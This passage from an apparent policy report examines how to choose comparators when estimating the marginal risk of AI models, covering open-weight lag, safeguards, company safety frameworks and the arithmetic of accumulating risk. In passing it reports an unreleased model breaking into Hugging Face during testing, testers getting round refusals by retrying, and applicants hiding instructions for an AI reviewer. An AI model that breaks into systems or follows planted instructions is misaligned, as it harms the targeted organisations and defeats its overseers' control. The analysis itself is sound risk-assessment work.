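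Price belongs in the description of the comparator too. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared models' costs. At advertised prices, Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, on hacking tasks that both always solved. A new model could match an older one's success rate per attempt and still let an attacker make over forty times as many attempts for the same money.

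### How quickly the best available model changes

A comparator that includes the best open-weight model changes whenever somebody releases a better one. Researchers measure the lag of open-weight models as the time since closed models first performed equally well.

The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January. Its estimate in October 2025 was three months. Epoch AI based the May estimate on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scores about 152 on the index. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro scored about 153 the previous November, which puts Kimi K2.6 about five months behind.

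AISI's estimate covers only hacking. AISI tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, the model did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. They also lack the active defenders that a well-protected network would have.

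AISI estimates an overall lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer estimate from 16 October 2026, which puts the lag in hacking at six to seven months, based on the later GLM-5.3. The two organisations used different tests, so these estimates aren't enough to conclude that the gap has started to widen. But AISI had warned that open-weight developers might not repeat the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026.

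Open-weight models that are only a few months behind closed models can still be much less capable if closed models are improving quickly. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it was released, but it found the model significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The developer of one of those closed models couldn't fairly claim that releasing it would add nothing.

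If open-weight models lag closed ones by four months, though, the claim could soon become roughly true. Suppose a closed model is well ahead of every open-weight model in January, and an open-weight model catches up in May. An assessor who repeated the comparison in May would find little or no marginal risk, although the closed model hadn't changed. A trial that took six months to plan, run and analyse might report results against an outdated comparator.

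This kind of question therefore has to name the comparison model and a date. A developer could also commit in advance to a rule, such as using whichever open-weight model scores highest on a named test one month before release. For biology, the developer would have to find a separate estimate of the lag, because AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its hacking results.

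### The same model with its safeguards on

Sometimes the model is the same in both groups and only the safeguards differ. If the intervention is removing a filter, or publishing weights that people can modify to remove refusals, the comparator is the model with its safeguards on. The difference, R(S with m unprotected) − R(S with m protected), measures the risk that the safeguards prevent. A company can use it to help decide whether the safeguards are worth their drawbacks, including the harmless requests they block.

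This comparison can make a dangerous product look well controlled. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 2% of novices complete a task with internet search, 10% with the unprotected model and 6% with the protected one. The safeguards prevent half of the increase over search, but novices using the protected model still succeed three times as often as those using search.

The result also depends on what else is in S. Suppose 9% of novices succeed with an open-weight model, and everyone the safeguards stop switches to it. The success rate with the protected model is then 9%, so the safeguards lower it by one percentage point instead of four. A test without the open-weight model would show whether the safeguards work on the product, but including it would come closer to showing how much harm they prevent.

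The comparison means little for a model whose weights are already public. AISI's testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by retrying the same task a few times.

### A human expert

Williams and colleagues, citing Wei and colleagues (2025), also list a human baseline, which compares a model's performance with people's on the same tasks. This comparison measures whether the model can do what a skilled person does. It is useful to a government that wants early warning of when machines could replace scarce specialists for attackers or defenders.

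This difference isn't a marginal risk as the formula defines it, because it compares a model working alone with a person and doesn't measure how the risk changes when people get the model. It could overstate the change, since a model might answer virology questions better than virologists do while novices fail to follow its advice. It could also understate the change, because very few people who want to make a biological weapon could recruit a willing virologist, whereas many could open an account with an AI company. A model that only equalled the virologist could therefore raise the risk considerably.

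The expert can become a proper comparator if a trial compares what novices achieve using the model with what they achieve when an expert advises them. This would show whether a model can take the place of a skilled accomplice. The experts' time would make such a trial expensive, and for weapons nobody could run it with the real task.

"Expert" also needs a definition. In its hacking tests, AISI labels tasks by the experience a person would typically need, which is three to ten years in computer security for practitioner tasks and ten years or more for expert tasks. Only 8 of the 70 tasks are at expert level, so a claim that a model "matches experts" would rest on very few tasks. A question should specify how long the experts have and which tools they can use, since an expert with an AI model may do better than either alone.

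Comparison with experts becomes less useful as a warning as models improve. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models are rapidly overtaking expert baselines. Once a model has outperformed experts on a set of tasks, a government learns very little from finding that the next model does too.

### The process the AI replaces

Many organisations replace part of an existing process with AI and want to know whether the new process is worse than the old one. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) offers a method for comparing the two when nobody knows the right answers. It defines marginal risk as R(new) − R(baseline), where the baseline is the process currently in use. The old process goes away, so the new one replaces it rather than adding to S.

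Their R is a list of separate risks, including safety, security, fairness, privacy and cost. One system beats another only if it is no worse on any dimension the assessors have selected and better on at least one. If an AI system is faster than the alternative but easier to attack, the assessors have to call the two incomparable and say what further tests or assumptions could show which is better.

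Their case study concerns an organisation that scores written applications. Two people score each application from 1 to 5 on several criteria, and a third steps in if the weighted scores differ by more than a set amount, such as one point. The proposal is to replace one of the two reviewers with a language model. Chen and colleagues had no record of which past decisions were correct, so they measured, among other things, how closely reviewers agreed and whether the AI's scores changed when someone reworded an application.

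The AI's scores were largely stable, but it agreed with human reviewers less than they generally agreed with each other. There were signs of a mild shift in favour of large vendors. The new process was faster but open to new attacks, such as an applicant hiding instructions to the model in a document.

These are sensible things for a buyer to find out, but the method relies on some generous assumptions. One is that the old process is tolerable, which people often believe because no one has noticed it cause a major failure. Another is that the AI brings no new kind of risk that would overwhelm the existing safeguards, which is part of what the buyer wants to know. Agreement is also a weak substitute for accuracy. Two human reviewers who share a prejudice will agree with each other, and an AI reviewer without it will appear unreliable.

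*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reports a similar comparison. Across 200 artificial cases of tender evaluation, the rate of inconsistent decisions was 0.2% lower for an AI and a person working together than for two people. The paper concludes that the new process is no worse and slightly better. If the figure means percentage points, the difference is less than half a case out of 200, which can't support "slightly better". Whether it supports "no worse" depends on the margin of error and on how much worse a result the organisation would accept.

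The comparison can also hide a change of scale. An organisation that reviewed 500 applications a year by hand might use AI to review 50,000. The risk per application could fall while the number of people wrongly turned down rose.

### Matching the comparator to the decision

The developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights can now finish the question about hackers, perhaps with "compared with the best open-weight model available on 1 October 2026, using the same software and with its refusals removed." If the developer also wants to know how much AI has helped hackers altogether, it needs a second question, in which the comparator is internet search with the AI answers blocked.

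| Decision | Comparator | What the difference measures | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether AI models need special rules at all | Internet search with AI answers blocked | The effect of having the model instead of no AI | What people can already do with existing models |
| Whether risk has grown too much over several years | A listed set of tools from a stated month | The change since then | Which model, or which other change, caused it |
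| Whether the present safeguards are enough for an upgrade | The developer's previous model | The effect of the upgrade | The combined effect of earlier upgrades |
| Whether to publish a model's weights | The best open-weight model on a stated date | What publication adds to what people can already download | The risk from models that are already public |
| Whether to keep or remove a safeguard | The same model with the safeguard on, and other models available | The harm that the safeguard prevents | The risk that remains with the safeguard on |
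| Whether to prepare for AI that can replace scarce specialists | Human experts with stated tools and time | The gap between the model's performance and theirs | Whether other people could make use of the model's ability |
| Whether to replace an existing process with AI | The process as it runs now | The change in risk from the replacement | Faults in the old process, and any change of scale |

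## Marginal risk or total risk: the argument over the comparator

Most of the comparators in the table above are for calculating marginal risk, which requires a subtraction. Some people object to the subtraction itself, arguing that if the total risk of a catastrophe is too high, it hardly matters that the latest model added only a little of it.

### The 2024 case for marginal risk

In early 2024, researchers and officials disagreed about whether developers should be free to publish the weights of their models. Opponents cited studies of how open models might help scammers, hackers and bioterrorists. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, replied that most of these studies left out a necessary comparison. For instance, one study found that open language models could give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic,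 but the same information was already on the public internet.

Kapoor and colleagues wanted to know how much additional risk society faces because a model is open. They name two main comparators. One is the technology people already had, such as web search, which gives the difference R(S with m) − R(S). The other is a closed model, which gives R(S with m open) − R(S with m closed).

If people can easily defeat the safeguards on a closed model, publishing its weights adds little risk, because the closed version was already dangerous. Kapoor and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that closed release is safe, and ask assessors to check how well its safeguards work.

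Their framework has six steps. Spear phishing, in which a scammer writes a fraudulent email for one particular victim, shows what each step involves:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. A lone scammer and a state agency would use different methods.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Scammers already write these emails by hand.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and laws against fraud.
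4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. A filter that catches a fraudulent email may catch it whether a person or a model wrote it.
5. Judge how easily people could defend themselves against whatever is new, perhaps with the help of AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how quickly models will become cheaper to run.

Steps 2 and 3 describe the comparator. Step 5 is easy to forget, but it belongs in the estimate because R(S with m) covers a period in which defenders can also respond to the model.

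Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven studies, one for each kind of misuse: spear phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, sexual images of real people made without their consent, and child sexual abuse material. Six of the seven analyses were incomplete. The studies of phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons had nothing for step 4. They add that an incomplete study isn't necessarily flawed, but it can't show by itself that open models have increased the risk.

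Kapoor and colleagues then worked through two kinds of misuse and reached opposite conclusions. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software flaws. Hackers had long used automatic tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program odd input until something breaks, and defenders could run the same tools first. They knew of no case of a malicious user successfully using an open model to find flaws. They also doubted that closed models were much safer, since a company can't easily tell a criminal looking for flaws from a security engineer doing the same.

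For sexual images made without consent, they judged the marginal risk to be considerable. People had made such images with Photoshop for years, and a Telegram bot had used older techniques to produce over 100,000 sexualised images of women. But once somebody had adapted an open image model to depict a specific person, people with no technical skill could use it, and there were already victims. Many of the models ran on an ordinary phone or laptop, so preventing their spread was generally not feasible.

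The judgement about images has stronger support because it relies on documented incidents, whereas the one about software flaws relies on an analogy with older tools and on the absence of known cases. A GRADE user would probably describe the second as a small estimated effect with very low certainty. Kapoor and colleagues call both analyses preliminary. They also say that the framework can't determine whether a model should be released, because it doesn't weigh the benefits of release and can't include unforeseen risks. The paper's 25 authors included employees of Meta and Hugging Face, which publish or host open models, although most worked at universities and non-profit organisations.

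### Two official reports

Later in 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, published a study of open weights that the government had requested. *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* covers marginal benefits as well as marginal risks, and describes quantifying either as extremely difficult. NTIA concluded that the evidence was insufficient either to justify restrictions on open-weight models or to rule out future restrictions. It advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it against thresholds and be ready to act.

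In practice this meant no restrictions for now. Someone who thought developers should have to demonstrate a low risk before publishing weights could have recommended restrictions based on the same evidence. As the sepsis example at the start showed, weak evidence doesn't determine a recommendation, and NTIA's default was a policy choice.

NTIA also saw closed models as a source of early warning. It expected open models to match them within months or years, so officials could test the best closed models for signs of what people would soon be able to download. One organisation that sent comments put the lag at about a year and a half, and another put it at six months to a year. Researchers measured shorter lags in 2026, so this method now gives less warning.

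The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by over 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses "marginal risk" in its discussion of open-weight models to mean the risk that a release adds to the risk already present. The report also warns that small increases from successive releases can add up to a large increase in total risk. Kapoor and colleagues' framework has no step to account for this.

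### What changed after 2024

Kapoor and colleagues were writing about models such as Llama 2 and Stable Diffusion XL, and their finding on software flaws is now out of date. By early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, AI agents could find previously unknown flaws. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release about the report, says that an AI agent placed in the top 5% of teams in a major cybersecurity competition in 2025, and that underground markets sell criminals ready-made AI tools that reduce the skill an attack requires. The British tests described in the previous section found strong hacking ability in open-weight models too.

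It is no longer reasonable to argue that the marginal risk is low because older tools do much the same job. This doesn't establish that open models have caused more successful attacks. Defenders have the same tools, and a Google agent called Big Sleep reportedly stopped criminals from exploiting a flaw in 2025.

At least one developer of open-weight models now treats the risk as serious enough to delay publishing a model's weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes how Z.ai released GLM-5.3. Selected security partners tested the model first, broader access followed, and Z.ai published the weights only after safety evaluations. Z.ai wrote the framework with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, so Z.ai is describing its own conduct.

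In biology, Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from early 2024 in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for an attack. Those studies tested much weaker models than people have now and concerned access to information rather than laboratory work, so they can't settle what a 2026 model adds.

The complaint that evaluations lack comparisons has held up better than the individual findings. Tse and colleagues say that most evaluations still don't measure models systematically against existing tools or other models. One exception is *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025), which divides a cyberattack into seven steps and assesses what AI adds to traditional methods at each one.

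### Small increases that add up

Alaga and Chen (2025) warn in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* that risk can accumulate to an unacceptable total even though each new model looks safe compared with a post-AI comparator, much as it did with the four invented models in the previous section.

The same could happen with a real harm, such as the sexual images that Kapoor and colleagues studied. Suppose a company publishes a new image model that is about as good at making them as the open models of 2024. The new model poses a considerable risk compared with Photoshop, but adds almost none compared with the models people can already download. The number of victims could stay as high as ever, and no release after the first few would appear to have contributed to it.

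Accumulation is also hard to notice when every company measures from a different starting point. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers use several comparators. Marginal risks add up to a total only if each one is measured from where the last one ended. If one company reports an increase over internet search and another reports an increase over a rival's model, the sum of the two figures is meaningless.

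*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* calls marginal risk a possible slippery slope for the same reason. It still recommends comparing a model with standard tools such as internet search, but rejects comparing it with every available model, because some widely available models lack adequate safeguards and can already cause significant harm.

A defender of the post-AI comparator can reply that it is the right comparator for a narrower question. If the old image models are on thousands of computers, withholding an equally capable new one won't help the victims. Kapoor and colleagues suggested acting against the specially adapted models and the distribution of the images, and either would probably do more good. On this view, researchers should use the post-AI comparator alongside a pre-AI one.

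Alaga and Chen also leave developers free to use marginal risk, but recommend that they state which comparator they are using, publish more about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Tse and colleagues ask developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend in capabilities should change the threshold for release.

The rest of their framework shows how hard it is to account for accumulation. They call for the most intensive testing of open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones, standard testing of models that equal them, and lighter measures for models well below them. But the best closed models keep improving, so an open-weight model well below them in 2026 could be more capable than any model that existed in 2024 and still qualify for the lighter measures. Tse and colleagues partly guard against this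 by also setting "red lines", outcomes they treat as unacceptable however the model compares with others.

Another reply is that defences improve as well. If laboratories that sell DNA screen their orders more carefully, or companies patch software faster, total risk can fall while models become more capable. Tse and colleagues account for this in their thresholds, so the same model could be acceptable in a well-prepared society and unacceptable elsewhere. But it is hard to know how well prepared a society is. The *International AI Safety Report* found little concrete evidence on whether such measures work against AI risks.

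### Limits on each step

Some critics object to limits on marginal risk because, as the previous section showed, a developer can stay below them by releasing smaller upgrades more often. A limit on the increase per month would be harder to evade than a limit per release, but only if it applied to all developers together. Suppose a rule lets each company raise the chance of some catastrophe by one percentage point a month. If ten companies use their full allowance, the chance rises by about ten points a month without any company breaking the rule. To prevent this, the companies would have to share one allowance, and someone would have to divide it among them.

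Small steps also let the developer of a closed model watch for harm after each one and withdraw the model if necessary, which this objection leaves out. A developer that publishes weights benefits much less from small steps, because it can't recall the weights.

### Whether other people's recklessness is an excuse

A moral objection is that other people's recklessness doesn't excuse one's own. If a laboratory that studies how viruses become more dangerous had such poor security that it had a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, few people would call that security acceptable because the director had learned that another laboratory was equally careless. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about aviation, where a company could hardly persuade a regulator to relax safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

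These examples are good arguments against copying one's competitors, but they are weaker arguments against using marginal risk than they seem. Anyone who calculated the marginal risk correctly would still condemn the laboratory and the airline. If one careless laboratory creates a 1% monthly chance of a pandemic, two that fail independently create a 1.99% chance (1 − 0.99²). The second laboratory adds 0.99 percentage points, nearly as much as if it were the only one. Likewise, an airline's crashes kill people who would not have died in its competitor's crashes.

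Low marginal risk is an excuse only when someone else would have caused the same harm anyway. Williams and colleagues give an example from biosecurity that comes closer to meeting this condition. If several laboratories already work with a virus, people may consider the added risk from one more to be relatively low, whereas work on a new pathogen would introduce a new danger. The excuse is still incomplete, because each laboratory is another place from which the virus could escape. They also point out that biosecurity research is strictly regulated, unlike frontier AI.

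The excuse is more troubling when it relies on a forecast. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) considers whether a company should count the systems it expects its competitors to release. Suppose two companies can each publish an equally dangerous model, and each expects the other to do so. Each concludes that its own model would add no risk, so both publish. Their forecasts are correct, but perhaps neither would have published if it had expected the other to hold back.

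### Three developers and one catastrophe

Causes are redundant when any one of them is enough to produce the outcome. An example with invented numbers shows how redundancy affects marginal risk. Suppose three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building a system that could kill everyone. The first such system built has a 10% chance of being safe and preventing anyone else from building a dangerous one, and a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe.

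With n developers, the chance that at least one builds the system is 1 − 0.2ⁿ, and the chance of catastrophe is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ).

| Developers | Chance that at least one builds the system | Chance of catastrophe | Rise from adding the last developer (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 |

If one of the three developers stops and the other two carry on, the risk falls from 89.28% to 86.4%, so each developer can truthfully say that its own marginal risk is 2.88 percentage points. These three marginal risks add up to 8.64 points, less than a tenth of the total, so the developers' calculations leave out the other 80.64 points.

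The previous section showed that marginal risks add up to the total when developers release their models in turn, as in the last column of the table (72 + 14.4 + 2.88 = 89.28). They don't add up to the total when every developer uses a comparator that includes both of the others. Each then counts only the risk a third developer would add, so nobody accounts for the first 72 points. If each developer instead compares itself with a world that has no developers, the three shares add up to 216 points, even though the chance of catastrophe can't exceed 100%.

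This matters less when the catastrophe is less likely. If each developer had a 1% chance of building the system and everything else stayed the same, the total risk would be about 2.67% and each developer's share about 0.88 points. The three shares would add up to 2.65 points, very close to the total. Someone can therefore ignore redundancy in this model only if they think AI catastrophes are unlikely. People who believe they disagree about the method may actually disagree about the 80%.

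The example also leaves out how developers affect one another. They use similar technology, so their successes and failures are probably correlated, which would make a third developer add even less than 2.88 points. But a third competitor might also make all of them hurry. If its arrival cut the chance of a safe system from 10% to 5%, the risk with three developers would be 0.992 × 0.95, or about 94.2%, and the third developer would add 7.8 points.

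A developer could have a negative marginal risk. Suppose the third developer is much more careful than the others, with a 50% chance of building a safe system, and each of the three is equally likely to finish first. The average chance of a safe system rises to about 23%, and the chance of catastrophe is about 76%, roughly ten points lower than with the other two alone. This is the best argument for a cautious company to join a dangerous race. The argument depends on the company's opinion of its own caution, which outsiders have good reason to doubt.

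### Why not measure total risk?

Given these problems, a limit on total risk might seem simpler than one on marginal risk, and other industries do set such limits. Ziosi and colleagues cite a US aviation standard under which a failure that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

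AI developers have little comparable evidence, and a limit of one in a million is of little use if honest estimates range from one in a thousand to one in a billion. Marginal risk is easier to measure, at least when the outcome is success at a task.

This advantage shrinks when researchers want to estimate harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) first estimates the risk from several kinds of cyberattack, such as ransomware against small businesses, assuming attackers gain nothing from AI. It then estimates the risk if all the attackers make full use of AI, and subtracts the first estimate from the second. This method therefore requires an estimate of the total risk with AI. The difference also measures the effect of AI as a whole, so it would be more useful to a government than to a company deciding about one model.

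Marginal risk makes most sense where AI worsens an existing risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* usually prefers it for risks such as cyberattacks, provided that the increase is expressed as an amount of harm rather than a percentage. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would mean far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

An entirely new risk may have no baseline to subtract. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) takes its baselines from historical rates, incident reports and expert advice, but notes that its scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system have no such baseline. A pre-AI comparator contains no advanced AI that could escape human control, so R(S) is zero and the marginal risk equals the total risk. The two measures differ only when the comparator includes other AI systems that might also escape.

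### The European transport rule

European transport regulators have a rule called GAMAB, from the French *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("globally at least as good"), which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. A supporter of marginal risk could cite GAMAB as proof that a mature industry can manage safety by comparison.

GAMAB requires each new system to be at least as safe as the one before, which is much stricter than a rule that tolerates small increases. If r₀ is the risk of the existing system, then r₁ ≤ r₀, r₂ ≤ r₁, and so on, so the risk never rises above r₀ however many systems follow. If each new system may instead be more dangerous by up to ε, the risk after n systems can be as high as r₀ + nε. With an allowance of one percentage point per release, the limit rises by twelve points after twelve releases.

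A new train also tends to replace an old one, whereas a new open-weight model adds to the earlier models that people have already downloaded. A model that is no more dangerous than its predecessor can therefore still increase total risk, for instance if the two are dangerous in different ways. Showing that a new system is no worse than the existing one is also reassuring only if the existing one is acceptably safe. Passengers and regulators had years of experience with the existing trains, but nobody has shown that the present level of AI risk is acceptable. An AI version of GAMAB would have to begin with a judgement about total risk.

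### Facts and responsibility

Suppose one of the three developers and a government agree on every number in the example above. The developer can change only its own conduct, so it compares three developers with two and finds a difference of 2.88 points. The government could stop all three, so it compares three with none and finds a difference of 89.28 points. Both calculations are correct, and they use different comparators because the developer and the government face different decisions.

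Researchers can investigate the facts that would improve either estimate, including whether an equally capable model is really available, whether people would switch to it, whether one developer's withdrawal would influence the others, and how quickly defences improve. Better evidence could show that the developer's 2.88 points should be 1 or 20. Companies that use their competitors' models to justify a release should have to produce some of this evidence, since Williams and colleagues found such claims hard to verify.

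No trial can determine whether a company may take part in something that would probably happen without it. Some people judge an action by the difference it makes, and for them 2.88 points is the relevant number, although that is still large when everyone's life is at stake. Others believe someone who knowingly contributes to a catastrophe shares the blame for all of it, even if two other contributors would have been enough to cause it. Evidence also can't settle how much total risk the public should accept, or whether developers should have to prove a model is safe before anyone has proved it is dangerous.

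Marginal and total risk are worth reporting separately, with the comparator stated each time. A developer's marginal risk is an estimate of what its decision would change, and it has no bearing on whether the resulting total is acceptable. If each developer considers only its own withdrawal, responsibility for the total falls in practice to a government or to the developers jointly, through an agreement.

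## Comparators written into company policies and laws

Some AI companies and regulators have written comparators into their rules. In a company's safety framework, one comparator can set the threshold at which a model counts as dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Another, usually a competitor's model, can let the company weaken those safeguards later. A company can therefore measure danger against the tools of 2021 but choose its safeguards based on its competitors in 2026.

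### Comparators that set a threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most complete wording. A model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. This is nearly a full PICO question. The population is people with a basic relevant technical background, the intervention is the model, the comparator is unlimited access to 2021 tools, and the outcome is the creation of a known threat. The main gap is that the framework does not quantify "meaningful".

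ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so a control group that matched this comparator would have search engines and manuals but no modern chatbot. Because access in this comparator is "unlimited", a model wouldn't cross the threshold merely by giving novices free access to material they could have paid for in 2021.

OpenAI also uses 2021 as an example date in one of its five criteria for including a risk in the framework, which is that the risk must be "net new". This means that the same kind of attacker couldn't produce the same outcome at the same scale and cost using existing tools, such as those available in 2021, without frontier AI. A harm that people could already cause may still count as new if AI makes it much cheaper.

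OpenAI's other thresholds use different comparators or none. For AI that speeds up AI research, a model reaches the High level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline. Researchers already had AI coding tools in 2024, so this comparator includes some AI. For cybersecurity, a model reaches the High level if it "removes existing bottlenecks" to large-scale attacks. OpenAI doesn't give a baseline year for this threshold, so it is unclear whether a bottleneck that an earlier model removed still counts as existing.

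The framework dates from April 2025, and OpenAI has since announced changes. In August 2026, OpenAI promised to "evolve" it in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The Next Web called this a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, and reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face during testing. On 1 September, OpenAI was still applying the framework to its model Astra, and *Path to Astra* linked to the announcement of the 2025 version. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had added safety cases and a safety review before a model could move to the next stage of development or release. Anyone who cites the 2021 comparator should therefore give the date of the framework version they are using.

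Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a later year for its comparator than OpenAI does. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, has a threshold for help with new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model to do what would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A footnote illustrates "otherwise" with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic's comparator therefore includes GPT-4, which OpenAI's excludes.

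The populations also differ. OpenAI's threshold concerns novices, while Anthropic's concerns a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. If a model crossed only one threshold, the difference in comparators might not be the reason. Anthropic also has a threshold for people with basic technical backgrounds, but it concerns AI that can "significantly help" them and doesn't name a comparator.

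One of Anthropic's comparators for AI research is the past speed of progress. A model may cross the threshold if progress becomes twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate Anthropic has observed without significant contributions from AI. For example, if computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each used to triple in a year, the overall improvement was ninefold. Twice that rate would mean two years' progress in one, an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). Once AI does much of the research, nobody can observe the rate of progress without it, so this comparator will rest on increasingly old data.

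Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks in February 2025. The table gives their wording as Williams and colleagues quoted it in October 2025. Companies revise these documents often (Anthropic published five versions between February and July 2026), so the older entries need checking before anyone relies on them.

| Company | Comparator for the threshold | Wording | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
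| OpenAI, biological and chemical | Tools of a past year, before modern chatbots | "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021" | April 2025 |
| OpenAI, AI research | The company's own researchers in a past year | "relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline" | April 2025 |
| Anthropic, new chemical and biological weapons | AI models of a past year | "access only to the best AI models as of 2023" | July 2026 |
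| Meta | Everything except the model itself | "would not occur without this particular model" | February 2025 |
| Microsoft | Current tools, including open-weight models | "over and above currently available tools and information" | February 2025 |
| Amazon | Public research and existing tools | "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools" | February 2025 |

Amazon gives internet search as its example of an existing tool. It is unclear whether a competitor's chatbot also counts, although Williams and colleagues think it might. If it does, Amazon's comparator gets stronger every year, even if the text doesn't change.

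Meta's thresholds are the hardest to cross because they depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If two companies release equally dangerous models, an attacker could use either, so neither is critical under this rule. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice. They also point out that Meta considers a model's benefits when it decides how to release anything below the critical level, which may lead it to accept weaker safeguards. Other companies may then compare their models with Meta's and weaken their own safeguards.

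The Frontier Model Forum warns that comparisons with current models can lead to "risk creep", its term for the accumulation of small increases described in the previous section. It also warns that an irresponsible developer could change the comparator for everyone by releasing a dangerous model. Meta's and Microsoft's thresholds are open to both problems. A comparator fixed in 2021 or 2023 avoids both, but the Forum objects that companies may be unable to keep to a fixed comparator while their competitors take less care, unless the industry adopts common standards.

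### Clauses that respond to a competitor's safeguards

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the frameworks referred explicitly or implicitly to competitors' models. Microsoft and Amazon include the reference in their thresholds. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had gone further by describing when they might apply weaker safeguards because of what someone else had done.

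| Company | What might justify weaker safeguards | Wording | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A competitor's model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards | "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" | April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Public models with similar capabilities and weaker security | "other publicly available models that have weaker security applied" | September 2025 |
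| Anthropic, replaced in 2026 | A competitor that passes a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | May 2025 |

The companies give similar reasons. Anthropic argued in 2025 that the additional risk from its models would be small in such a situation. OpenAI says a careless competitor could raise the risk that exists anyway and limit how much OpenAI's safeguards could reduce it. Google DeepMind considers some protections much less valuable to society unless all relevant companies adopt them.

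None of them gives cost as a reason, but Williams and colleagues suspect it is one, because safeguards are expensive and slow a company down. They add that caution can also benefit a company, for instance by attracting customers or preparing it for future regulation.

An earlier version of Google DeepMind's clause was narrower in one respect. As the Frontier Model Forum quotes it, the comparison was with widely available models that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". The September 2025 wording requires only that the other models have weaker security, so Google DeepMind could use them as comparators even if there were evidence that they had contributed to severe risks.

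OpenAI has put limits on its own clause. It must rigorously confirm that the competitor's model is as dangerous as OpenAI thinks and lacks comparable safeguards. It must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must stay more protective than the competitor's, and it must share information to support this claim.

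The last limit requires OpenAI to remain more careful than the competitor, but its safeguards could still lose most of their strength. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100, and OpenAI's scored 80 while a careless competitor's scored 20. OpenAI could drop to 21 and still meet the requirement. The main protection is therefore the judgement about overall risk.

The Frontier Model Forum mentions a compromise in which developers promise to be at least as strict as the current industry standard, and share enough information for others to check. This compromise has much the same weakness, since the promise loses value if the standard falls.

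### What a company would have to establish

Williams and colleagues divide the case for lowering safeguards into three steps:

1. The competitor's model has crossed the threshold. This is hard to judge even for a company's own model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stricter protections while it was still working out whether the model needed them. For a competitor's model, a company may have only published results, which can be incomplete or exaggerated.
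2. The competitor lacks equivalent safeguards. Some safeguards are secret, and others, which developers apply before release, may not show in a model's behaviour. Two companies can also get equally good protection from different techniques.
3. Weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk. The company has to decide how large an increase is meaningful, then work out which safeguards it could reduce and by how much.

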